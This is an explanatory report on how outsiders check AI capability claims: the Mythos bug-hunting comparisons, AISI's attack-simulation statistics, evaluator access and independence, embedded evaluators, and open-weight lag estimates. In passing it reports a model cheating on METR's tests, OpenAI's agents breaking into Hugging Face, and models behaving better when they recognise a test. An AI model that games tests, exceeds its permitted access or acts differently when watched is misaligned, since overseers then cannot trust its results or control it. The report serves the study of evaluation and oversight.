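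The main objection is that AISLE had already done much of the searching, and finding the relevant lines in a large codebase is far harder than spotting a flaw in a few lines. *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that the models received detailed context, such as which parts of the code to examine, a description of the flaw and hints.

A model can detect every flaw in isolated code that is known to be flawed and still produce mostly false alarms when it searches a whole program. A commenter in the online discussion *Small models also found the vulnerabilities that Mythos found* counted 18 correct detections out of 18 in AISLE's results, but also 12 false alarms out of 18. If a program had 10,000 functions and ten contained a flaw, a model with those rates would flag all ten, plus two-thirds of the other 9,990. Only about one warning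 in 670 would be real.

The objection also applies to Mythos, though less strongly, because Mythos didn't search whole programs unaided either. Anthropic's setup ranked files by how likely they were to contain bugs, sent separate agents to different files, and used a final agent to filter the reports. A small model might do much better with the same support. Fort argues that many cheap models searching everywhere would find more bugs than one brilliant model that has to guess where to look, but his test can't establish this because it used isolated code.

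Finding a flaw is also only part of an attack. Anthropic's researchers write in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) that they were most concerned by Mythos's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine these into complete attacks. AISLE's results don't rule out that Mythos is better at this, and neither does a second report discussed in The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles*.

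Released models have also reproduced a result in mathematics. After OpenAI announced its ten results in August, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable proved one of them in their ordinary chat interfaces, according to a comment quoted by Mowshowitz in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. If the users gave no hints, this is better evidence than a bug hunt with many hints, but the users still knew which problem to pick. Anyone who starts from an announced result knows that a solution exists and that an AI system can reach it, whereas the first developer had to discover this by trying problems that might have led nowhere.

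A fairer comparison would give an open-weight model the whole program, with the same tools and budget as Mythos, and count every false alarm. It should also include programs in which Mythos found nothing. Outsiders could run the open model's half of that test today, but to compare the results with Mythos's, they would need to know Anthropic's budget, setup and list of failures.

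## What do evaluators with special access add to a company's report?

Some outsiders can see more of a developer's setup and failures than the public can. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and two private research organisations, METR and Apollo Research, test models before release. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Tech Policy Press' *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*. Everyone else depends on what the evaluators and developers publish. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, a piece for the journal *Science*, Holz points out that results on unreleased models remain largely inaccessible outside the companies that produce them.

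An evaluator who has an agreement with the company may be able to test a version that customers never get. Charnock and colleagues list options such as checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training), a helpful-only variant, the model's full written reasoning and the ability to turn off its filters. They still class all of this as black-box access. But an evaluator who can turn off the filters doesn't have to work out how many of the answers came from another model, as users of Fable 5's API had to.

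OpenAI gave outside testers early checkpoints of GPT-5, according to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*. The testers looked at hacking, deception, planning laboratory work and long unsupervised tasks. One of their measures was METR's time horizon, which is useful for comparisons because METR applies it to several developers' models.

Special access can also keep an evaluator's queries private. According to Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), Anthropic lets outside evaluators use an API that doesn't store their queries. AISI received an early version of one Anthropic model on 22 September 2025 and checked its findings by varying key features of the test environments.

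Some evaluators see documents as well as models. For one review of an Anthropic risk report, METR read five passages that the company removed from the public version, along with a draft of an internal review. Anthropic also answered more than two dozen questions from METR, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

METR publishes such reviews itself and tries to mark the conclusions that depend on non-public evidence. Its *Sabotage Risk Report Opus 4.6 Review* (2026) also assesses Anthropic's redactions, including whether METR agrees with the company's reasons for them. Other findings appear only as a summary in the developer's card, and the developer decides how much to include. For example, a one-line summary of METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol might have included the 11.3-hour figure but not the cheating.

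The US government publishes less about its checks on new models. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) reports that the government released 132 pages of records on its framework after the group Protect Democracy requested them and sued. Marcus thinks the records revealed the framework only "very partly". The Cato Institute (2026) accepts that details useful to attackers should stay classified, but objects that the secrecy gives worried readers no real assurance and leaves room for suspicions of favouritism. Secret results may inform release decisions, but outsiders can't use them to compare models.

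### Ten runs of a simulated network attack

AISI has run one of its tests, a 32-step simulated attack on a computer network, on models from more than one developer. Claude Mythos Preview completed the whole attack in 3 of 10 runs, a newer checkpoint in 6 of 10, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

These results are a better basis for a ranking than two system cards, because a single outside party set the task and counted the successes. But ten runs are very few. The simple error formula from the first section works badly with so small a number (it would give a model that failed all ten runs an error of zero), so it is better to use the Wilson interval:

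interval = ( p + z²/2n ± z√( p(1−p)/n + z²/4n² ) ) / ( 1 + z²/n )

Here p is the share of successful runs, n is the number of runs and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. For 3 successes in 10, the first two terms in the numerator add up to 0.492, the term after the ± is 0.343 and the denominator is 1.384. The limits are (0.492 − 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11%, and (0.492 + 0.343) / 1.384, or about 60%.

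| Model | Completed runs | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |
| Newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 31 to 83% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 11 to 60% |

The newer checkpoint finished twice as often as Mythos Preview, but the intervals overlap widely. Fisher's exact test, which suits small counts, gives a p-value of 0.37, meaning that if the two versions were equally able, a split of their nine successes at least this uneven would occur by chance about 37% of the time. If the true success rates were 30% and 60%, AISI would need about 42 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of finding a significant difference.

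Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had equal results, but with ten runs each, the true gap could be as large as about 36 points in either direction. The data therefore don't support any ranking of the three, though the newer checkpoint is the best guess for first place.

The same data are much stronger evidence that each of the three models can complete the attack under AISI's conditions, because each did so at least three times. For a decision about safeguards, that may matter more than whether the success rate is 30% or 60%.

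AISI could learn more from the same runs by comparing how far each attempt got. A run that stalls at step 31 and one that stalls at step 2 both count as failures in the table, though they suggest very different levels of skill. More runs would still not show how the models perform against real networks. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results informative outside the test settings.

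### How much access, and for how long

"External evaluation" can mean a few days of queries or months inside the company. Charnock and colleagues propose three access levels so that evaluators and developers can state what kind of access they mean. Each level specifies how deeply evaluators can access the model and how much information they get about it.

| Level | Access to the model | Examples of the information | When it may be suitable |
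|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box | System prompt; the developer's brief statements about its internal tests | A minor update, or a model that poses little risk |
| AL2 | Grey-box, which here includes further training on the evaluator's own data | Sampling settings, number of test items, confidence intervals | A significant jump in capability |
| AL3 | White-box | Full internal test reports; design of the agent's harness | A step change in capability, or a release decision that depends on the results |

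For comparing capabilities, the information in AL2 may be as useful as the deeper access. It includes the sampling settings and sample sizes that public records often lack, so an evaluator could repeat the developer's test under similar conditions. At AL1, the evaluator may have to accept the developer's word. For instance, OpenAI once told METR, without showing it the results, that METR's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal ones, which is reassuring if true.

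Deeper access lets evaluators retrain the model or look for hidden abilities, but it also increases the risk of a leak. An evaluator who sees output probabilities might work out parts of the model's architecture, and one who tests several companies' models could accidentally carry know-how from one company to another. Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage these risks with protections that other industries already use, such as temporary accounts.

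What evaluators can add also depends on how much time they have. Under the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, at least 20 business days (four working weeks) is appropriate for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues say in one place that Apollo Research and AISI had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, and in another that they had one week. With three weeks or less, evaluators usually can't design new tests, build a harness for the model or repeat tests that failed for technical reasons.

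A short evaluation can make a model look less capable than it is. Suppose an evaluator spends four weeks on model A and four days on model B, and only A completes a difficult hacking task. The evaluator may have needed two weeks to find the prompt and tools that let A succeed. A reader can't treat B's failure as a sign of lower ability unless the report states the time spent on each model.

A longer evaluation has a drawback too, because the developer may keep changing the model during those 20 days. The thorough result would then apply to a version that was never released. The evaluator could repeat a small part of the test on the final version to check that the score hasn't changed.

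### Assurance levels and minimum conditions

Access describes what an evaluator could see. *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes a separate scale, the AI Assurance Levels, for how much confidence readers can have in an audit's conclusions. At higher levels, auditors rely less on information from the company, make fewer assumptions, and examine the whole organisation, whereas lower-level audits mostly assess one system.

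| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited assurance, with considerable reliance on the company's information | The best of current practice |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements and a broader view of its risks | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
| AAL-3 | Fewer assumptions and a wider examination than AAL-2 | Not yet feasible |
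| AAL-4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

At the start of 2026, only the first level existed in practice. METR's later arrangement with Anthropic appears closer to AAL-2, because METR's staff can look at Anthropic's internal systems themselves. AAL-4 is very hard to reach. An auditor would have to establish, for example, that the company had not kept a second set of test results elsewhere.

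A high assurance level means that the auditors had good grounds for their conclusions, not that the model is highly capable or safe. Those conclusions can go out of date within days, because developers keep changing models and the software around them. *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore recommends that each finding include the conditions under which it holds, and that it lapse when they no longer apply. For a benchmark score, those conditions would include the model version and the harness.

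AEF-1, a 2025 standard by Conrad Stosz and colleagues, sets minimum operating conditions for external evaluations. One condition is that evaluators have enough technical access to assess the characteristics they are testing, so the access they need depends on the claim. The ordinary API is enough to measure how often a commercial service refuses harmless questions, but testing the model's best performance in biology requires a version that doesn't refuse.

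Charnock and colleagues see a gap in AEF-1 and the EU Code because neither specifies which kind of access is necessary in which case. Two evaluators could both claim to have had sufficient access and mean quite different things. Even so, with a shared minimum, evaluators would not have to negotiate every condition anew with each company.

### Who pays, who chooses the tests and who may publish

An evaluator with excellent access may still have reasons to go easy on the developer. Under the criteria for independence in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), an evaluator shouldn't hold equity in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally.

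Anthropic pays its first embedded evaluator, the consulting company Accenture, directly for its evaluation work, and the two companies have run a joint business group since announcing a partnership in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the companies they assess. Accenture is large enough that it may not depend on Anthropic financially, but it would probably fail the letter's stricter test.

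Nonprofit evaluators can avoid this by raising their own money. Over six months in 2026, METR raised about $71 million in commitments for work that includes assessing risks and investigating AI incidents. But evaluators can depend on a company for more than money. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes them as subordinates who need developers' permission to use the models. An evaluator that publishes a damaging report might not get access to the next model.

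METR's recent history is some evidence against that worry. METR helped document how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, which embarrassed OpenAI, yet OpenAI later agreed to give it further access. But OpenAI was under heavy public pressure by then, so a less prominent evaluator might fare worse when there is less pressure.

The developers also choose the evaluators and much of what they examine. OpenAI says it usually lets outside teams apply their own methods to a particular capability. METR will be able to set its own priorities in its new assessment of OpenAI, but only within one training run. To limit developers' influence, *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that companies and auditors disclose their financial ties, use standard terms that stop a company from shopping for a favourable auditor, and require a waiting period before anyone leaves one to work for the other.

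Whether the developer can block publication may matter most to readers. Suppose ten evaluators examine a model and three find serious problems. If the developer blocks those three reports, readers see seven favourable ones and can't tell that the others exist. This is the same problem as a developer reporting only its best benchmarks, except that outsiders wrote the reports.

Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets, as Reuters reported in a story carried by NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Their concern is legitimate, but the information they want to protect can also be important for judging a model's risks. Anthropic became more open during the negotiations, according to one of Reuters' sources, and is now developing three tiers:

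- In the first tier, evaluators investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic can redact parts of the report, and the evaluators can challenge the redactions in public.
- In the third, they have access similar to an employee's, with publication rights like those in the second tier.

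SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the first tier, and METR is in the third. Anthropic could therefore have stopped an unfavourable report from SecureBio, so a favourable one should persuade readers somewhat less than the same report from METR, however good SecureBio's work is. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio broader rights after its current review.

### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

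In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving independent evaluators access like that of its own employees, and OpenAI's Sam Altman promised the same. Later that month, both companies signed the White House accord, along with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and NVIDIA. According to NPR, the accord is voluntary and includes a pledge to have "an independent external auditor or evaluator" assess the companies' safety practices.

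On 29 September, Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argued for such access. Outsiders often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The problems behind the Hugging Face incident arose much earlier, so such a test could not have caught them. A model can also do damage inside the company before release, and the outcome depends partly on how well the company monitors it. Models increasingly recognise when they are being tested, so they may behave better in tests than in use.

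By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access as the company's risk assessment teams. Customer data, legally privileged information and the model's architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The table covers both companies' programmes and draws on ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* for several of the OpenAI entries.

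| Evaluator and company | What it examines | Does it help to compare capabilities? |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | The company's risks, incidents and practices | Indirectly |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in the August risk report | Partly, as a check on claims about Anthropic's own models |
| Accenture at Anthropic | Model evaluations, adversarial tests and whether models behave as intended | Possibly |
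| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | No |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and the quality of its monitoring | No |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The scope and quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Internal states of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers | No |

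Apollo's pilot is the best documented of OpenAI's four. Apollo Research announced in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) that six of its staff would work within OpenAI for four months. OpenAI will give them relevant code, training data and results, and let them query intermediate checkpoints, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*. But the access covers only agreed claims, models and periods. OpenAI may withhold material because of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but not because it is unfavourable.

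*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo's summary of the terms for publishing its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Readers may therefore get a conclusion without its evidence, but they should at least know that evidence is missing.

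Critics say this falls well short of employee-like access. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees and that none can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the organisations, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Assessors can ask to speak to employees whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance.

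Mowshowitz welcomes the programme and praises the choice of partners, but he concludes that it doesn't meet Altman's September pledge. The published terms support his conclusion, because they let evaluators examine only agreed claims and talk only to approved staff, limits that employees don't usually face. Anthropic has come closer to its own promise with METR, though its other evaluators have much less access so far.

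Even full access wouldn't necessarily help readers. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) discusses how to make the results of such arrangements useful, and the distinction between access and evidence matters for capability claims. Six people with company laptops could spend four months inside a developer and publish a sound report on its monitoring, but that report wouldn't help readers judge whether the developer's model writes better code than a rival's.

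Most of the embedded work is about whether a company's tests, monitors and decisions are good enough for the risks it takes. Comparing capabilities instead requires results for several models on the same tasks. AISI's network simulation and METR's time horizon both provide such results, and neither requires an evaluator to read a company's internal messages.

Embedded evaluators could still improve a comparison if their assignments covered it. They could check which version of a model produced a published score, how many attempts the model had, and whether the developer left out other benchmarks it ran. Outsiders have no other good way to find out about omitted benchmarks. To compare two companies fairly, the same evaluator would need similar rights at both. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but the scope of its work at OpenAI is much narrower.

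### What the law requires

The main laws and codes on advanced AI deal with risks, and none requires a developer to prove a claim that its model is more capable than a rival's. Ordinary rules against misleading advertising still apply to such claims.

In Europe, developers that signed the Code of Practice must give qualified independent evaluators adequate access, information and time. The access that counts as "appropriate" depends on whether the standard is "best practice", "the state of the art" or "more innovative" methods, which Charnock and colleagues believe correspond to AL1, AL2 and AL3. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to enforce the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models, and it can request access to a model to evaluate it.

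California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new frontier model, and to state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. New York's RAISE Act, a similar law, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Illinois goes further with SB 315, which from 1 January 2028 will require frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to commission independent compliance audits and publish summaries of them, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026). A compliance audit could establish that a developer ran the tests it had promised. The auditors may determine whether the published summary includes the scores or enough detail to repeat the tests.

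## How far do open-weight models trail closed ones, and how does the evidence change the answer?

People usually measure the gap between open-weight and closed models by how many months ago closed models reached the level open-weight models have reached now. Estimates from 2026 range from about two months to eight, and both the lowest and the highest are for the same model, DeepSeek V4 Pro.

The testers measured different things. Epoch AI uses its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, a page on a personal website, uses the Artificial Analysis index instead. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) ran most of the benchmarks in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* themselves, for the research firm SemiAnalysis. CAISI tests models in several fields. Two other estimates cover only hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading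 Open Weight Models on Cyber?* uses the institute's own tasks, and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* uses a hacking version of Epoch's index.

| Measure and data | Tester | Open-weight models | Date | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Best available, 2023 to October 2025 | October 2025 | 3 months (7 points) |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | 2026 | 4 months (8 points) |
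| Artificial Analysis index | *How far behind is open-source AI?* | DeepSeek V4 Pro; GLM-5.2 | 2026 | 2.2 months; 3.4 months |
| Four agentic benchmarks | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6; GLM-5.2 | August 2026 | 4.8 months; 6 months |
| Nine benchmarks, two of them private | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | May 2026 | 8 months |
| Nine benchmarks, one of them private | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About 6 months (4 on hacking) |
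| Hacking tasks and simulated networks | AISI | GLM-5.2; DeepSeek V4 Pro | July 2026 | 4 to 7 months |
| Hacking version of Epoch's index | Barry | GLM-5.3 | 2026 | 6 to 7 months |

The Chinese company Z.ai makes the GLM models. CAISI did not state its GLM-5.2 result in months, so the table uses the release dates of the closed models that CAISI found similar.

These estimates don't make clear whether the gap is closing. AISI's estimate has fallen from the 6 to 10 months it measured on hacking for most of 2025, while Epoch's has risen slightly. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gave 4 to 8 months, using other organisations' data. Cloutier and colleagues see a steady trend, with open-weight models catching up in half the time in each new era of AI. But they have only three eras, and the last step depends on which closed model they start from. The catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 4.8,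 close to half, if they start from Claude Opus 4.5, but only to 6 if they start from GPT-5.2.

### How to calculate a lag

An analyst calculates a lag by picking a score and counting the days between the release of the first closed model to reach it and that of the first open-weight one. Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch's index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released on 18 November 2025, had already scored 153.5. The lag is therefore 153 days, or about five months.

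Another analyst might measure the lag from a former closed leader that K2.6 beats, such as GPT-5, which scored 150.0 and came out on 7 August 2025. The lag is then 256 days, or more than eight months, for the same model on the same index.

Epoch recalculates the index many times from random resamples of the benchmark results, and treats an open-weight model as level with a closed one if it scores higher in at least 5% of the recalculations. This rule gives the average lag of four months. If Epoch required the open-weight model's actual score to be higher, the average would be six months. Missing data can also make the lag look shorter, because a model with few benchmark results has an uncertain score and so reaches the 5% threshold more easily.

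A lag in months and a gap in points can grow at different rates. On 20 April, the best closed model on the index was GPT-5.4 Pro, 6.1 points ahead of K2.6. Three days later OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro, and the gap grew to 7.8 points. The lag grew by only three days, because it is counted from November, when closed models passed K2.6's level. If neither side then released anything for half a year, the gap would stay at 7.8 points while the lag grew by six months.

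A short lag doesn't mean open-weight models are about to match the best closed ones. AISI's estimate of four to seven months compares GLM-5.2 with Claude models from November 2025 and February 2026. Those Claude models predate Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 brought some of the largest jumps in hacking ability AISI had ever observed. The open-weight Kimi K3 came out three months later and was still far behind. UK AISI / CAISI (2026) found that K3 could not run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 exploit tasks, while the strongest closed models did so in 20 on average. In AISI's 32-step simulated attack, K3 reached step 17 on average and the strongest American models reached step 28.5.

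The estimated lag also depends on which score an analyst picks. At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model scored 0% on CyScenarioBench, a test of long hacking tasks, according to Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. Closed models first succeeded in early 2026, and Kimi K3 has succeeded since. That suggests a lag of several months for a first success, but the lag for solving half the tasks could be much longer.

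### Two months or eight for DeepSeek V4 Pro

DeepSeek's two months come from figures that put V4 Pro level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, while CAISI found it similar to the older GPT-5. To combine its nine benchmarks, CAISI used a method from school testing, in which the probability that a model solves a task is

P = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ))

Here θ is the model's ability and δ is the task's difficulty. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, weighting five fields equally. It then reports ability on a scale where 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. V4 Pro has 800 points, Opus 4.6 has 999 and GPT-5.5 has 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, Opus 4.6 should succeed about 76% of the time and GPT-5.5 about 93%.

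Most of V4 Pro's deficit comes from three tests that DeepSeek's report omits: CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles), PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). The table gives simple averages of CAISI's scores.

| CAISI's tests | V4 Pro (%) | Opus 4.6 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three that DeepSeek's report omits | 40.7 | 56.3 | 76.0 |
| The other six | 87.8 | 87.2 | 91.8 |

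A reader who saw only the other six test results would agree with DeepSeek that V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6, but CAISI's choice of tests is more convincing because it was made in advance.

The three omitted tests may show a larger gap mainly because they are harder. On four of the other six tests, all three models score at least 90%, which leaves little room for a gap. V4 Pro might also be weaker on PortBench and the ARC-AGI-2 set because they are not public and it had learned the answers to public tests. But it also trails Opus 4.6 by 14 points on CTF-Archive, which is public (CAISI estimated V4 Pro's score from part of the test).

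CAISI's 2025 evaluations also support this explanation. CAISI found that Kimi K2 Thinking trailed GPT-5 by only half a point on MMLU-Pro, a test of general knowledge, but by 33.5 points on the hacking test Cybench. In its first evaluation of DeepSeek models, CAISI also found the largest gaps in software engineering and hacking, where the best American model solved over 20% more tasks than DeepSeek's best.

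CAISI may be biased because it is part of the US government. Its first DeepSeek evaluation came with a statement from the Commerce Secretary that "American AI dominates". CAISI also compares models by country, which differs slightly from comparing open and closed models because OpenAI's gpt-oss is both American and open-weight. Still, CAISI ran V4 Pro on hardware it rented, used DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced DeepSeek's score on GPQA Diamond, so a badly configured model is unlikely to explain the eight-month gap.

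### Contamination and practice for the test

A model can score unusually well on a public benchmark without having seen its questions. Its developer can write thousands of practice tasks that closely resemble the benchmark and reward the model for solving them. The model then improves on that kind of task, perhaps without getting much better at other work. A private test set doesn't prevent this, because the developer can still train on similar tasks.

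In 2024, researchers at the data company Scale AI built GSM1k to test whether models had memorised GSM8K, an older public test of school mathematics. They had people write roughly 1,200 new problems of the same style and difficulty, and gave models both sets. A model that had memorised GSM8K should score lower on the new problems. Several families of open-weight models did, including Microsoft's Phi, while the leading closed models showed little sign of memorisation.

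Those models are now obsolete, but Epoch still sees evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private benchmarks. It thinks this is plausibly because open-weight developers tune more aggressively to public tests, and warns that the real gap may therefore be longer than its four-month estimate.

Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was roughly between Claude Opus 4.7's and Opus 4.8's. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives the model's scores on a public and a private software test.

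| Software test | GLM-5.2 (%) | Opus 4.8 (%) | GPT-5.5 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (public) | 75.3 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| PortBench (private) | 41.7 | 60.7 | 78.0 |

GLM-5.2 is 5.7 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public test and 36.3 points behind on the private one. This looks like strong evidence that GLM-5.2's public score flatters it. But the comparison with Opus 4.8 gives a different result once the difficulty of the tests is taken into account. Opus 4.8's odds of success are about 2.2 times GLM-5.2's on both tests, while GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times GLM-5.2's on the public test and 5 times on the private one. (The odds are approximate, because PortBench gives partial credit.)

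If GLM-5.2's public score were inflated and the closed models' scores were not, GLM-5.2 should have fallen further behind both of them on PortBench. It fell further behind only GPT-5.5, so either Opus 4.8's public score is inflated to a similar degree or GPT-5.5 is unusually good at the kind of work PortBench tests. CAISI's figures contradict Z.ai's claim, because GLM-5.2 scored well below even the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, but they are weaker evidence about the cause.

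Open-weight models can also do well on new questions. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test* reports a November 2026 experiment by the security company A Security, which built web applications with planted flaws for the test. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93% of the flaws in every run. GLM-5.3 and Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best of five closed models, each found 86% per run.

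Each test environment had only 14 flaws, so 93% is 13 flaws and 86% is 12. The closed models came from Google, xAI and OpenAI, with none from Anthropic, and all the models worked inside A Security's own system. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that open-weight models lead in hacking, but it does show that they don't always fall far behind on new questions.

The experience of Cloutier and colleagues suggests that even newer benchmarks can make open-weight models look better than they are. They chose recent tests to limit memorisation, and Kimi K3 may score higher than Claude Fable 5 when the results are combined. Yet SemiAnalysis prefers Fable 5 for its daily work. Cloutier and colleagues attribute this preference partly to Anthropic's better products, such as Claude Code, but largely to the limits of benchmarks.

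### Prompts, servers and long tasks

A tester can make an open-weight model look worse by running it badly. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for GLM-5.2's mathematics tests, and the scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models and thinks it probably underestimated them slightly.

Faults at hosting companies can also lower a model's scores. CAISI avoided them with GLM-5.2 by running the weights itself. It used a compressed version because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its own customers, and it confirmed that this version reproduced Z.ai's scores on two tests.

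Some of the gap probably comes from a real difference in training. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed developers may be able to train directly on user feedback. A company whose product handles millions of coding sessions could learn which changes programmers keep or undo. Developers of downloadable models receive less of this information because many people run the models outside the developers' own services.

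AISI's results suggest that open-weight models are weaker on long tasks. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, which implies a lag of four months. In the 32-step attack, it matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. Its overall result was level with that of the older Opus 4.5, which implies a lag of almost seven months. AISI can't tell whether GLM-5.2 lacked the hacking skill for the next step or failed to follow a long plan. AISI also considers the 32-step result weaker evidence than the short-task result, because it has few simulated networks and many short tasks.

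The gap would look different if testers gave each model the same budget in dollars rather than tokens. AISI estimates that a full run of the simulated attack costs about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. Someone could run V4 Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. The extra runs would help if V4 Pro's failures were partly bad luck, but not if it always got stuck at the same step.

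### If the closed side had only its developer's scores

All these estimates rely at least partly on outsiders who ran the closed models. For Mythos Preview on SWE-bench Verified, using the developer's figure instead of an outsider's raises the score by 4.3 points. Anthropic published 93.9%, while CAISI, which had access to the model, measured 89.6%.

| Source of the Mythos Preview score | Mythos Preview (%) | GLM-5.2, run by CAISI (%) | Gap (points) |
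|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 89.6 | 75.3 | 14.3 |
| Anthropic | 93.9 | 75.3 | 18.6 |

Using Anthropic's score makes the gap 30% larger. CAISI's scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other testers', probably because of its prompts, agent software and token limits, so the larger gap doesn't mean that Anthropic exaggerated. GLM-5.2 might also have scored higher in Anthropic's setup.

Higher scores for closed models can lengthen the lag but can't shorten it, provided the tests and the open-weight scores stay the same. Even a small change in score can add months, because the lag runs until the release of the first open-weight model to catch up. In Cloutier and colleagues' comparison, Kimi K2.6 passed Opus 4.5 with 56.3 points, 4.8 months after Opus 4.5 came out. If Anthropic's own figures had put Opus 4.5 above 56.3, K2.6 would no longer count as having caught up. The lag could then grow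 to as much as 6.7 months, when GLM-5.2 came out with 72.4 points.

Relying on published scores would also remove some tests from the comparison, which can have the opposite effect.

| Estimate | Likely change if the closed side had only its developer's scores |
|---|---|
| Epoch's index, 4 months | Unclear: higher closed scores would lengthen the lag, but fewer results would make the 5% rule easier to meet |
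| Artificial Analysis index, 2.2 and 3.4 months | Probably longer, if developers published scores for all the tests in the index |
| Cloutier and colleagues, 4.8 months | Longer, possibly 6.7 months |
| CAISI on V4 Pro, 8 months | Probably shorter, because CAISI's private PortBench would drop out |
| AISI, 4 to 7 months | No estimate, because the closed developers don't publish scores for AISI's full set of tasks |
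| Barry, 6 to 7 months | Unclear, for the same reasons as Epoch's general index |

Someone who relied on safety reports for the closed models' results could overestimate the gap, because published scores tend to favour those models, or underestimate it, because the tests on which open-weight models do worst may be missing. Z.ai published no hacking results for GLM-5.2, so comparisons of hacking ability depended on outsiders' tests even for the open-weight model.

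### Closed models that the public can't use

Public comparisons leave out some of the strongest closed models, which makes closed models look weaker than they are. Epoch includes only models with enough public benchmark results, and warns that leading developers don't always release their best ones. CAISI could test Mythos Preview despite its restricted release. On ExploitBench, a test of turning software flaws into working attacks, the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Including Mythos Preview increases the closed lead from 19.3 points to 35.8. The lag in time stays the same, because closed models had passed GLM-5.2's level earlier.

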